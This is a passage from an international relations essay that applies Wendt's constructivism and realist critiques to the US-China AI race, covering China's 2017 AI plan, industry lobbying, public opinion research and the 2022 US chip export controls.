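Suppose both governments now learn that the original assessment was false. Each still has a reason to continue, because a country that stops alone falls from 2 to 0. Wendt gives two general reasons why states find it hard to leave a situation they created. A system of distrust rewards competition and punishes generosity, so it may prevent any of them from behaving differently. Governments have also made commitments to voters and allies in their existing roles, and would suffer for breaking them.

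Wendt's example of an escape is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership stopped agreeing on Lenin's doctrine that capitalist and socialist states must clash. Gorbachev then recognised that aggressive Soviet conduct had helped to keep the conflict going. Besides making the withdrawals that Wendt counts as self-binding, he cut Soviet forces by more than he asked of the other side, and he spoke to Western governments as partners before they had agreed to be partners. Wendt calls this last tactic altercasting, drawing someone into a role by treating them as though they already had it. It fails if the other side takes the gains without reciprocating. In the game's terms, Gorbachev accepted some risk of getting 0 to raise Western confidence in Soviet restraint above two-thirds.

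Realists explain this differently. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union's economic and political troubles were so severe that it could no longer afford an empire in eastern Europe, and that it no longer needed one because nuclear weapons gave it a cheap defence. He writes that many declining empires have presented a necessity as a virtue. After Gorbachev was gone, Russia adopted a military doctrine that emphasised the first use of nuclear weapons and began to treat its neighbours the way great powers usually do.

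In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) agrees that nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but he thinks another leader might have responded to the same decline with aggression. He seems right that decline better explains why Moscow had to act than how it acted. Russia's later conduct supports both men to some extent. Russia was weaker in the 1990s than the Soviet Union had been in 1985, so weakness alone does not produce restraint. But a Western government that relied on Russia's new attitude lasting would have been disappointed.

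The episode also suggests that a state can risk making the first concession when misjudging its rival would not be fatal, as was the case for the Soviet leader. An AI laboratory that paused would have less protection if its competitor could use the pause to gain a lasting lead, so the government behind it would need to be more confident about its rival or have some other safeguard.

### Could a government ever be confident enough?

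Mearsheimer derives competition between states from five assumptions. He shares two with Waltz, that states live under anarchy and that they want to survive. He adds that every state has some ability to hurt others, that no state can ever be certain what others intend, and that all states think strategically. Uncertainty about intentions does the most to undermine the kind of confidence the game requires.

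Wendt accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that Mearsheimer's conclusions follow from them. He repeats that states act on probabilities, which they judge from what they know about each other. He adds that realists' own explanations rely on such knowledge, as when Mearsheimer blames extreme nationalism for wars or Stephen Walt says that states balance against threats and not simply against power. In each case, Wendt argues, ideas explain what the theory attributes to material strength.

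A realist can reply that uncertainty is enough to cause conflict, even without nationalism or aggressive states. Copeland makes this argument in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), in a review essay on Wendt's 1999 book. Two states that want only security may still fight if neither can tell that the other wants only security. An aggressive state has good reason to appear peaceful while it is weak, and Copeland complains that Wendt does not deal with deception. His second point is harder to answer. A state that is sincerely peaceful today may become aggressive after a revolution or a change of leader, and foreign diplomacy may have little influence over this. A prudent government therefore worries about losing ground to a peaceful neighbour, in case the neighbour turns aggressive once it is ahead.

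Copeland thinks Wendt has made this problem worse for himself. Constructivists emphasise that states can change, and Wendt leaves domestic politics aside to study what states do to each other. But if a state can change for domestic reasons, its conduct towards others today is a poor guide to its conduct in ten years. Wendt's degrees of internalisation are also hard to tell apart, which makes that conduct an even poorer guide.

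His point can be added to the game. Suppose again that the prize is 3 and the American government is 80 percent confident that China will hold back now, but it also sees a one-in-four chance that China, having held back, will start racing later. Its confidence that China will hold back throughout is then 80 percent of three-quarters, or 60 percent. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races, even though neither government has misread the other and both may be entirely sincere. Any chance above one in six that China will start racing later would be enough to make the American government race now.

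This calculation treats a betrayal in ten years as being as bad as a betrayal tomorrow. A later betrayal would often do less harm, because the United States might notice the change and have time to catch up. If being caught holding back were worth 1 instead of 0, the country would need only 50 percent confidence to hold back, so 60 percent would be enough. Copeland's argument is strongest where a state cannot make up for a late start, or where a state could hide a change of course until it was too late. Inspections and early warning can weaken the argument even if they don't make the two governments like each other.

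A constructivist would also ask where the one-in-four chance comes from. British and French politics change too, sometimes suddenly, yet Washington does not race against Britain and France in case they turn hostile. It must be using something besides the possibility of change to decide which countries might become dangerous. The chance may also depend on what Washington does. Wendt thinks reassurance from abroad can affect a country's domestic politics, and threats presumably can too. If the American government raced as insurance against a future Chinese hard-liner, it might help that hard-liner gain power.

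This answers Copeland only in part, because he is concerned with changes that no foreign government controls, and some are bound to happen. Wendt himself says that domestic causes may shape states more than their dealings with each other do, and that, if so, a theory that takes their interests as given would be more suitable. Officials in Beijing face the same uncertainty about the United States, where a restrained president may have a less restrained successor.

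### What a lead is worth

People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage can avoid the argument about confidence. They are in effect valuing racing alone at 5 or more, which means a government should race whatever it believes about the other government.

Constructivists answer that the size of the prize depends partly on what people expect the winner to do with it. The American government would worry about exports and perhaps its own prestige if Japan gained a year's lead in AI, but it would worry about coercion if China gained the same lead. The technology and the length of the lead are the same in both cases, but the United States loses more in the second because it expects worse treatment from China.

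The payoff for holding back alone affects how confident a state must be that the other will also hold back. A state that regards the other as an enemy might put this payoff at −4, since it expects the winner to conquer or disarm it. It would need to be about 86 percent confident to hold back, so a government that was 80 percent confident would race. A state that expects to survive as a somewhat poorer rival might put the payoff at 1, and would hold back if it was more than 50 percent confident. A hostile story can therefore start a race just by making defeat seem terrible, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of what the other country will do next.

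The payoff from winning also depends on what a government wants from the other country and expects it to do. The ability to coerce China is worth a good deal to an American government that intends to use it, or that thinks it must disarm China before China disarms the United States. It is worth much less to one that wants Chinese customers and expects to be left alone. Some gains from AI, such as better medicines or cheaper software, depend little on who the other country is, but those gains alone give a government little reason to deny them to others.

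Realists can reasonably reply that a government cannot know today what it would do with an overwhelming lead, let alone what its successors would do. States have sometimes developed new ambitions once they had the means to pursue them. This is Copeland's problem applied to the winner. If the worst case is possible, a more generous view of the winner would not protect the loser.

Wendt writes that the world outside our beliefs still constrains them, and that we may suffer for getting it wrong. His example is Montezuma, who supposedly took the Spanish for gods. Many historians now doubt the story, but the principle holds for AI. Whether a model can disable another country's defences depends on the model and the defences. People's beliefs about the model's owner affect whether they expect an attack, but they may expect one that never comes or fail to expect one that does.

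### Where the beliefs come from

The argument so far has not explained where the ideas that change a government's mind come from. Mearsheimer considers this the weakest part of the constructivist case. He asks why, if ways of talking about the world determine how states behave, some become dominant and others don't. He thinks constructivists have little to say about this, and that when they do try to explain such a change, they point to material causes such as economic crisis or nuclear weapons. Talk would then reflect power and wealth, as realists think it does. He adds that nothing in the theory ensures that the next dominant set of ideas will be gentler than realism, and that it could well be something like fascism.

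Wendt can grant the last point, since he holds that social construction may produce conflict as easily as cooperation. On the main point, he replies that states keep an idea alive by acting on it, so which ideas seem plausible depends heavily on past conduct. He also allows that changes in material power can affect relations between states, but only if the effect depends on some deeper understanding between them. This is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to refute, because one can nearly always find an earlier understanding behind any effect of power. Mearsheimer's question needs a definite answer in the case of the AI rivalry. If American officials came to speak of a race because Chinese companies had started to produce excellent models, the talk explains little of the rivalry. It explains more if they spoke of a race well before that, or if the same Chinese progress had earlier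 struck them as harmless.

Mearsheimer also argues that, by constructivists' own account, states behaved as realists expect from about 1300 to 1989. Some constructivists regard the five centuries before 1300 as an exception, because feudal lords spoke of unity and mutual obligation. But Mearsheimer cites a study by Markus Fischer, who found that the lords observed these norms mainly as a matter of form, and that they sought exclusive control of territory, made alliances and settled their quarrels by force. Mearsheimer concludes that realism fits at least twelve hundred years of history.

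Wendt objects, much as he did to Waltz, that describing power politics does not explain it. This time he also disputes the description, since most states today follow most international law most of the time and great powers no longer tend to conquer small ones. His first objection is sound, because a long record of power politics does not show what caused it. But a pattern that persists through so many changes of religion, government and technology is harder to explain if ideas cause power politics than if anarchy does.

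Fischer's finding also gives reason not to study the AI rivalry through speeches alone. If lords could talk of unity while fighting over land, ministers can talk of cooperation while building weapons, or talk of a race while selling chips. Wendt can answer this point because he locates shared understandings in what states do as well as what they say. But researchers then have to compare speeches with budgets, licences and deployments.

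### Survival, and whether states share norms at all

Wendt's claim that most states now live among rivals relies heavily on the fact that so few states cease to exist. In *Wars, Hotel Fires, and Plane Crashes*, Krasner (2000) praised much of Wendt's book, including for showing that a constructivist can still believe in objective facts, but Fiammenghi reports that he did not accept the argument from state survival. Powerful states have easier ways to control weak ones than conquering them. A small country may keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations while a larger one chooses its finance minister, and its survival is then no evidence of respect for sovereignty.

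Wendt had already acknowledged, in a footnote to his 1992 article, that spheres of influence and informal empires exist alongside sovereignty. He could add that it matters to the people of a small country whether an army occupies it, and that states which once annexed their neighbours now usually feel obliged to deny doing so. Those are fair points, but the survival of states is still not a measure of restraint. Krasner's objection also applies well to AI, because a government that supplies another country's models and data centres might gain considerable power over it without challenging its borders.

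Fiammenghi goes further and questions whether the slogan "anarchy is what states make of it" is both new and true. If it means that relations between states are social and can change, Waltz already knew this and nobody in the field denies it. If it means that all the states in a system live by the same norms, Fiammenghi thinks it is wrong. In his view, Wendt moves from the first meaning to the second by treating shared ideas as shared norms. In May 1940, Belgian and German leaders both knew that their countries were enemies, but this did not mean that Belgium had adopted a norm of destroying other states, since it was defending itself.

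Fiammenghi uses history to argue that the cultures Wendt describes did not exist. Wendt admits relapses under Napoleon and Hitler. Fiammenghi adds the wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland and the crises that led to the First World War, and doubts that a rule can survive so many exceptions. In his view, states also change course too quickly for a culture that is supposed to last for centuries. France, for example, helped to mediate a peace in 1739 and was soon fighting in a war that threatened the existence of another major power.

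Fiammenghi also defends Waltz against the charge that he assumed all states are selfish. In Waltz's theory, states can want almost anything, as long as they are not all, or nearly all, permanently peaceful. A state may then have to act against its own values because of what others might do, as Britain did when it allied with Stalin against Hitler. The security dilemma also works gradually. Realists need not claim that anarchy makes everyone assume the worst at a first meeting, so the story about the aliens refutes a position that Waltz did not hold.

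Wendt's account of predators is a partial reply. He argues that a single aggressor does much less damage if the other states already trust each other enough to combine against it. Waltz's condition may therefore be too strict for a large system. Wendt's argument helps little when there are only two states, because there are no others to join against the aggressor. And if one of the two is a superpower with an overwhelming lead, even a large coalition might fail.

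Fiammenghi's criticism seriously weakens the idea of cultures that cover a whole system for centuries, but it weakens the self-fulfilling prophecy much less. The two governments in the game share no norms, but each estimates what the other will do, and one false estimate can start a race. Waltz's condition raises a different problem for the prophecy, because one of the two governments may never have intended to hold back. The belief that it was hostile would then have been correct from the start, so it could not have made itself true.

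### Four tests

That possibility is a matter of evidence, and four questions can help to settle it for a particular dispute.

**Did the hostile label come before the conduct that was supposed to justify it?** If American officials called China a racer only after it had started to race, the label was a response, but an earlier label may have helped cause the race. The dates need care because each government tends to start its account with something the other did. An early label can also be an accurate forecast, perhaps based on secret information. In the game, the false assessment came before the Chinese race, but a true one would have too. Researchers therefore have to look for evidence of what the labelled government was planning before it could have known about the label.

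**Did policy change while capabilities did not?** In the game, the American government changed its policy because its confidence fell, although neither country's chips had changed. Realists would expect policy to follow power. But in Copeland's version of realism, governments also respond to trends, so a government might restrict a weak competitor because it expects that competitor to be strong in five years. The forecasts officials had at the time therefore matter as much as the state of the technology. If one country made a large advance and the other did not change its policy at all, that would also suggest that power matters less than realists think.

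**Is the hostility mutual?** Wendt's cycle is complete only when both sides have come to see each other as hostile. If only one government does, the hostility more likely comes from its domestic politics or ambitions. Mutual hostility is limited evidence for the cycle, since an ordinary security dilemma between two frightened states would also produce it. It helps to know whether each side's view hardened in response to specific acts by the other, and whether both sides mean the same thing by words such as "competition".

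**Would the hostility continue if it no longer served the country's interests?** A government that drops a restriction as soon as someone offers it a good bargain was probably following its interests. But if it keeps the restriction at a loss, it may have come to see opposition to the other country as part of what it stands for, which is Wendt's third degree of internalisation. Researchers can't observe these motives directly, but they can look at moments when hostility became more damaging, for instance when companies lost a large market or allies refused to cooperate. Financial losses alone are not enough evidence of the third degree, because realists expect states to accept them for the sake of safety. Stronger evidence would be a policy that officials keep even though their own advisers tell them it makes the country less safe.

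## China's 2017 AI plan and the American story of a race

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council aimed for Chinese AI to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and lead overall by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results, and called for laws, ethical rules and ways to assess the safety of AI systems.

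In its best-known phrase, the plan calls for China to become the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no word for "the", so the phrase could describe the world's leading centre or one of several. The ambition is real on either reading, because the State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition. But wanting to lead does not make a state an enemy in Wendt's sense, since rivals want to lead too. Americans who read the plan had to decide whether it was an industrial policy, of which China has many, or a bid for dominance.

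### From a plan to a race

American defence and technology circles took notice at once. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, so he had other reasons to draw senators' attention to China. A year later the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

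Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many other members came from the industry. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission thus turned a general worry into specific proposals, and some of its people went on to carry them out. *WIRED* traced the chip controls of 2022 to officials including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

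By July 2025 the race was official US policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and have the government, above all the Pentagon, buy more AI.

The meaning of winning changed over time. For some of Biden's officials, it meant reaching AGI, or AI that does most intellectual work as well as people, before China, a prospect that worried them. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said winning meant that the world would run on American technology rather than China's. A government that wants to reach AGI first has reason to keep its best chips at home, while one that wants the largest market share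 has reason to sell them.

### Who promoted the race, and for what

In *When the Chips are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how technology companies used the race with China to seek policies they wanted. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold the race. The article, based largely on the paper, uses testimony, lobbying campaigns and submissions to government to compare each speaker's claims with what that speaker was asking for.

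| Speaker | Claim about China | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China spends three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia will | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's safety bill would let China take the lead | No such bill |
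| American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta | Differing state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese autocratic AI | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia, the chipmaker | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

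OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and invokes it to support every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

That may be true, but the cases do not quite prove it. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while both were warning about China. The warnings may have persuaded the Pentagon, or it may just have needed the software. Officials' own records, or a comparison with similar companies that never mentioned China, would help show which, but the article offers neither. It does show that companies made the argument repeatedly, to different audiences and for different ends, which suggests that they expected it to work.

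The article also discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where the author works. The foundation concentrates on global catastrophic risks, so a sceptic might expect an article it helped fund to favour regulation. But the author names two of the foundation's other grantees, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, among the groups that shaped Biden's approach to China, and an article written to please the funder would probably have left them out.

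The companies deserve the same treatment, because people can be right about a conclusion that benefits them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests largely in the energy companies, chips and data centres such a contest would need. Someone who sincerely believed that forecast would have made the same investments, though they can also be called a conflict of interest. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Those who warned that China would become a close competitor have been right so far, since its best models now trail American ones by months.

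Still, one country can be close behind another in AI without pursuing the same goal. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it is a decisive race for AGI and whether the first to finish wins a permanent advantage. Advocates of the race often present the plentiful evidence of competition as though it also supported those two claims.

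### The race as an argument against regulation

Within the United States, people most often invoke the race to oppose rules on AI. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight because oversight would slow it down and let its opponent win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters warned that America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. In a speech at a Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance had said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries.

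Abiri does not dispute that there is a contest, but he asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He argues that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by skipping safeguards would last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that going faster makes the country safer on balance. He cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months as evidence against a lasting lead. He questions whether regulation slows companies down, pointing to companies that say clear rules help them and to environmental standards that he credits with producing Tesla and BYD. On safety, he argues that racing without oversight puts the same dangerous tools in the hands of criminals and hostile states.

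The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. A lead of a few months would be worth little if AI were like most software, which competitors soon copy, but it might be worth a great deal if the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research. Abiri would then have to rely on his third reply, that a faster country may be no safer if it cannot control what it builds. His second is plausible for well-designed rules and says little about bad ones. (Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, and anyone who discounts Andreessen's essay because of his investments should at least know that. It doesn't affect the logic in either case.)

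Appeals to the race with China have not always succeeded. Congress never enacted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, although its supporters invoked the race. California's safety bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release, and a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would help China. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use and might give the public a false sense of security.

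### How common the language is

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched more than seven million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI. They counted an article as describing AI as a competition if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "strategic advantage" appeared within about twenty characters of a mention of AI. Competition was the most common of the four, with 1,702 occurrences, 728 of them in 2020. But it appeared in only 1.3 percent of that year's articles on AI, and its share had peaked in 2015. Most articles about AI reported on companies and products without any such framing.

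The count is also broad because it includes competition between companies. The largest source was PR Newswire, a press release service, with 380 occurrences. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30 percent of the total. Some of these releases must have been boasts about a firm's competitive advantage. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often journalists wrote of a race with China, though they suggest that companies used the language of competition more than most newspapers did.

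*Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article by McInerney, cites a 2018 estimate that Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 two years later. Search result totals are a crude measure, and writing about AI of every kind was growing fast. The phrase still spread widely, and readers who followed foreign policy would have seen it more often than the 1.3 percent figure suggests.

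CSET's *Mainframes* is more useful for understanding why people talk about competition. Its researchers read articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* and recorded whether each speaker invoked competition to explain the world, to criticise the idea of competition or to urge a change. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often invoked competition to urge a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, which agrees fairly well with the account in *When the Chips are Down*. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments did so most often. China may be missing from this list only because the researchers read three English-language outlets.

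McInerney focuses on the kind of opponent the language describes more than on how often it appears. She collected American coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts and analysed its wording. She found writers presenting the contest as a clash of civilisations between a Confucian China and a Judeo-Christian America. One journalist attributed China's supposed advantage in AI to the docility its citizens had learned from Confucius, and an American general contrasted his country's Judeo-Christian "moral compass" with the foundations of other societies. McInerney connects this to the older fear of a "Yellow Peril" and to American alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s, when Japan was a democracy and an ally.

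The Japanese comparison is McInerney's best evidence, because realists would not expect the same alarm about an ally that depended on American protection. They might answer that officials worried about Japan as an economic competitor and never restricted or armed against it as they have China. McInerney chose striking passages, as this kind of analysis has to, so her article shows that the language exists and where it comes from, but not how much of the coverage contains it. However common it is, the language matters for Wendt's categories, because governments that compete over chips can bargain, but Beijing has little to offer if the quarrel is about what the Chinese are. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that Palantir's technology chief went further in February 2025, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with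 China".

### Whether it changes anyone's mind

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe their early experiment on this in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told every American in their sample that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official. Others read a warning, attributed to Elon Musk, that the race could lead to catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read nothing more. Everyone then said how much they agreed that America should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and how much they agreed that it should work with China even if this meant losing some of its advantages.

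Only the Musk message had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist message had almost no effect. Most people in the study weakly supported both investing and cooperating, apparently seeing no contradiction.

Zhang and Dafoe had already told everyone, including the control group, that a race was beginning. The official's message may have failed because that opening sentence had already had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that talk of a race fails to persuade people. Their experiment compares arguments about what to do in an arms race. Testing the phrase itself would require a group who never saw it.

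Later research does not fill the gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the features of proposed AI rules in seven countries, but not the story around them. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese people preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The race may have made people in the two leading countries wary of sharing control. Equally, people in the other five countries may want international rules because their own governments could do little alone, as a realist would expect.

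American opinion on AI leadership seems to depend heavily on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated American leadership at least six out of ten in importance. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it important. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups that want AI companies restrained. Many Americans seem to like the idea of leading but would not give up much safety for it.

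RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership than people who knew little. The researchers infer that the worry comes from broader views of China, not from AI itself. As a constructivist, Wendt would expect this, since he holds that the meaning of a capability depends on who has it. But the result would be the same if Americans had sensible reasons, unrelated to AI, to distrust China.

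### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong term. Scholars generally use it for rivals that build up their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Scharre argued that military spending on AI is too small to fit this definition. Figures in Transformer support his point about size. The Pentagon's request for AI grew roughly 31 percent a year, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 figure was still only about 0.2 percent of the whole defence request.

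Military budgets may be a poor measure of an AI arms race. Private companies pay for most American AI, and a model trained for office work may also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, about seven times what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. Battleships had no civilian use, so their cost was a fair measure of the naval race. Military spending on AI, however, could stay small even as AI became very important to the military. But if civilian investment counts as part of an arms race, the term covers nearly all modern industry and no longer distinguishes much.

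*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies, for example, publish models that Americans can download.

Scharre did not think dropping the term would remove the danger. He worried that militaries would rush AI into use before testing it properly, and that each would automate more of its decisions to match the other's speed, until people no longer controlled the fighting. Two states could do this on modest budgets. His argument is therefore more an objection to the phrase than to the fear behind it, and it changes the remedy. Limiting the number of weapons would do little about poor testing, but shared testing standards might help even if both countries kept competing.

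Realists do not need to defend the phrase "arms race" either. Brands (2025) uses it in the title of *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, but he argues that great powers always compete over technology, because the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set the era's rules. On that view, the American story of a race describes what strong states ordinarily do, and it is unsurprising that people tell it.

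### The four tests applied

The order of events does not clearly favour either side. Most American talk of a race with China followed the 2017 plan, in which the State Council openly aimed to lead in AI, so Americans who called China a competitor were responding to something real. But the plan was also a response. The Pentagon had been looking to AI to stay ahead of China and Russia since 2014, the White House had published its own AI research strategy in 2016, and the State Council noted that developed countries were already making AI a national priority. Some stronger American claims seem to have come before any evidence for them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The government did not provide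 the money, so this early and possibly false claim did not start anything.

American policy changed at least once without a matching change in capabilities. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later said the model showed that Trump had been right, but its release cannot have been the reason for the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised the previous July. A change of president explains the decision better than either Chinese progress or a new view of China, since both administrations believed in the race. This is a problem for constructivists as well as realists. Biden treated the race as a reason to withhold technology and Trump's advisers treated it as a reason to export it, so belief in the race does not explain either choice by itself. It may explain why people on both sides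 of the argument felt they had to show that their policy would beat China.

Talk of a race has come mostly from Americans. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The competition itself is more mutual. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) compare government documents from the United States, China and the European Union, and expect the American and Chinese contest for leadership to intensify. They suggest that a desire for status may drive it. Such a motive fits the 2017 plan fairly well, and neither Waltz's concern with survival nor the companies' lobbying would account for it.

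There are signs that American talk of a race is affecting the Chinese debate. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that such talk is reshaping how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for those in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a small example of Wendt's cycle, but it is only one remark, and the speaker had a reason to want Americans to feel responsible.

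The companies' attachment to the race looks like Wendt's second degree of internalisation, in which people follow a role because it serves their interests. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while he was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, facing regulation at home, he warned the Senate about China. Nvidia, which loses sales to export controls, talks about winning the race by selling. Most of these firms would probably change their position if another were more profitable. The voters who would accept a Chinese lead in return for safer AI do not seem to need the race either. Officials are harder to judge, because the policies they adopted in the name of the race did not cost the United States very much until the chip controls, which closed off part of a large market to American companies.

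## The 2022 chip export controls and China's push for self-reliance

China had been trying to end its dependence on foreign chips since at least 2014. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration made it much harder for anyone in China to buy the chips that train advanced AI models, or the machines that make those chips. China has since put more public money into its own chips and limited exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. These responses look at first like a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which Washington treated China as an enemy and China began to act like one, but a realist would say that China would have pursued self-reliance without the controls.

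### What the rule restricted

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories, even if they only serviced a foreign machine. Short accounts of the controls tend to leave out much of this. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), for example, mentions only advanced semiconductors designed in the United States.

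The rule could also cover foreign-designed chips if their maker used certain American software, technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses these, so a Taiwanese company making chips for a Chinese customer might need permission from the US government.

The controls were still not quite a ban. Officials would normally refuse a licence, but they promised to decide case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the US or friendly countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the thresholds for factories at logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a lower number means a more advanced process), DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Factories making simpler chips for cars or washing machines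 could still buy most American equipment.

The Bureau justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. It also cited the goal of China's 2017 AI plan, which is ambiguously worded. In the rule, the Bureau wrote that China intended to become "the world leader" in AI by 2030, but in the press release published the same day, an official said "a world leader". The controls would probably have been the same with either wording.

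Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine that February for showing that export controls could harm adversaries as well as deny them technology.

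Other officials sounded more reassuring. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen as saying that the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. It also quotes an industry expert who said that five years earlier he would have called such rules "an act of war".

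Sullivan and Yellen may both have been sincere. But weapons laboratories, hospitals and online shops use the same chips, so the United States could hardly get as far ahead as possible in them without slowing Chinese civilian work. Officials in Beijing therefore had to decide which of them to believe, much as Americans had to decide how to read the 2017 plan. The earlier sliding scale suited what Wendt calls rivals, who can accept each other's progress. Sullivan's new aim was closer to enmity, though he applied it to only a few technologies and left most trade alone.

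### Telling civilians from soldiers

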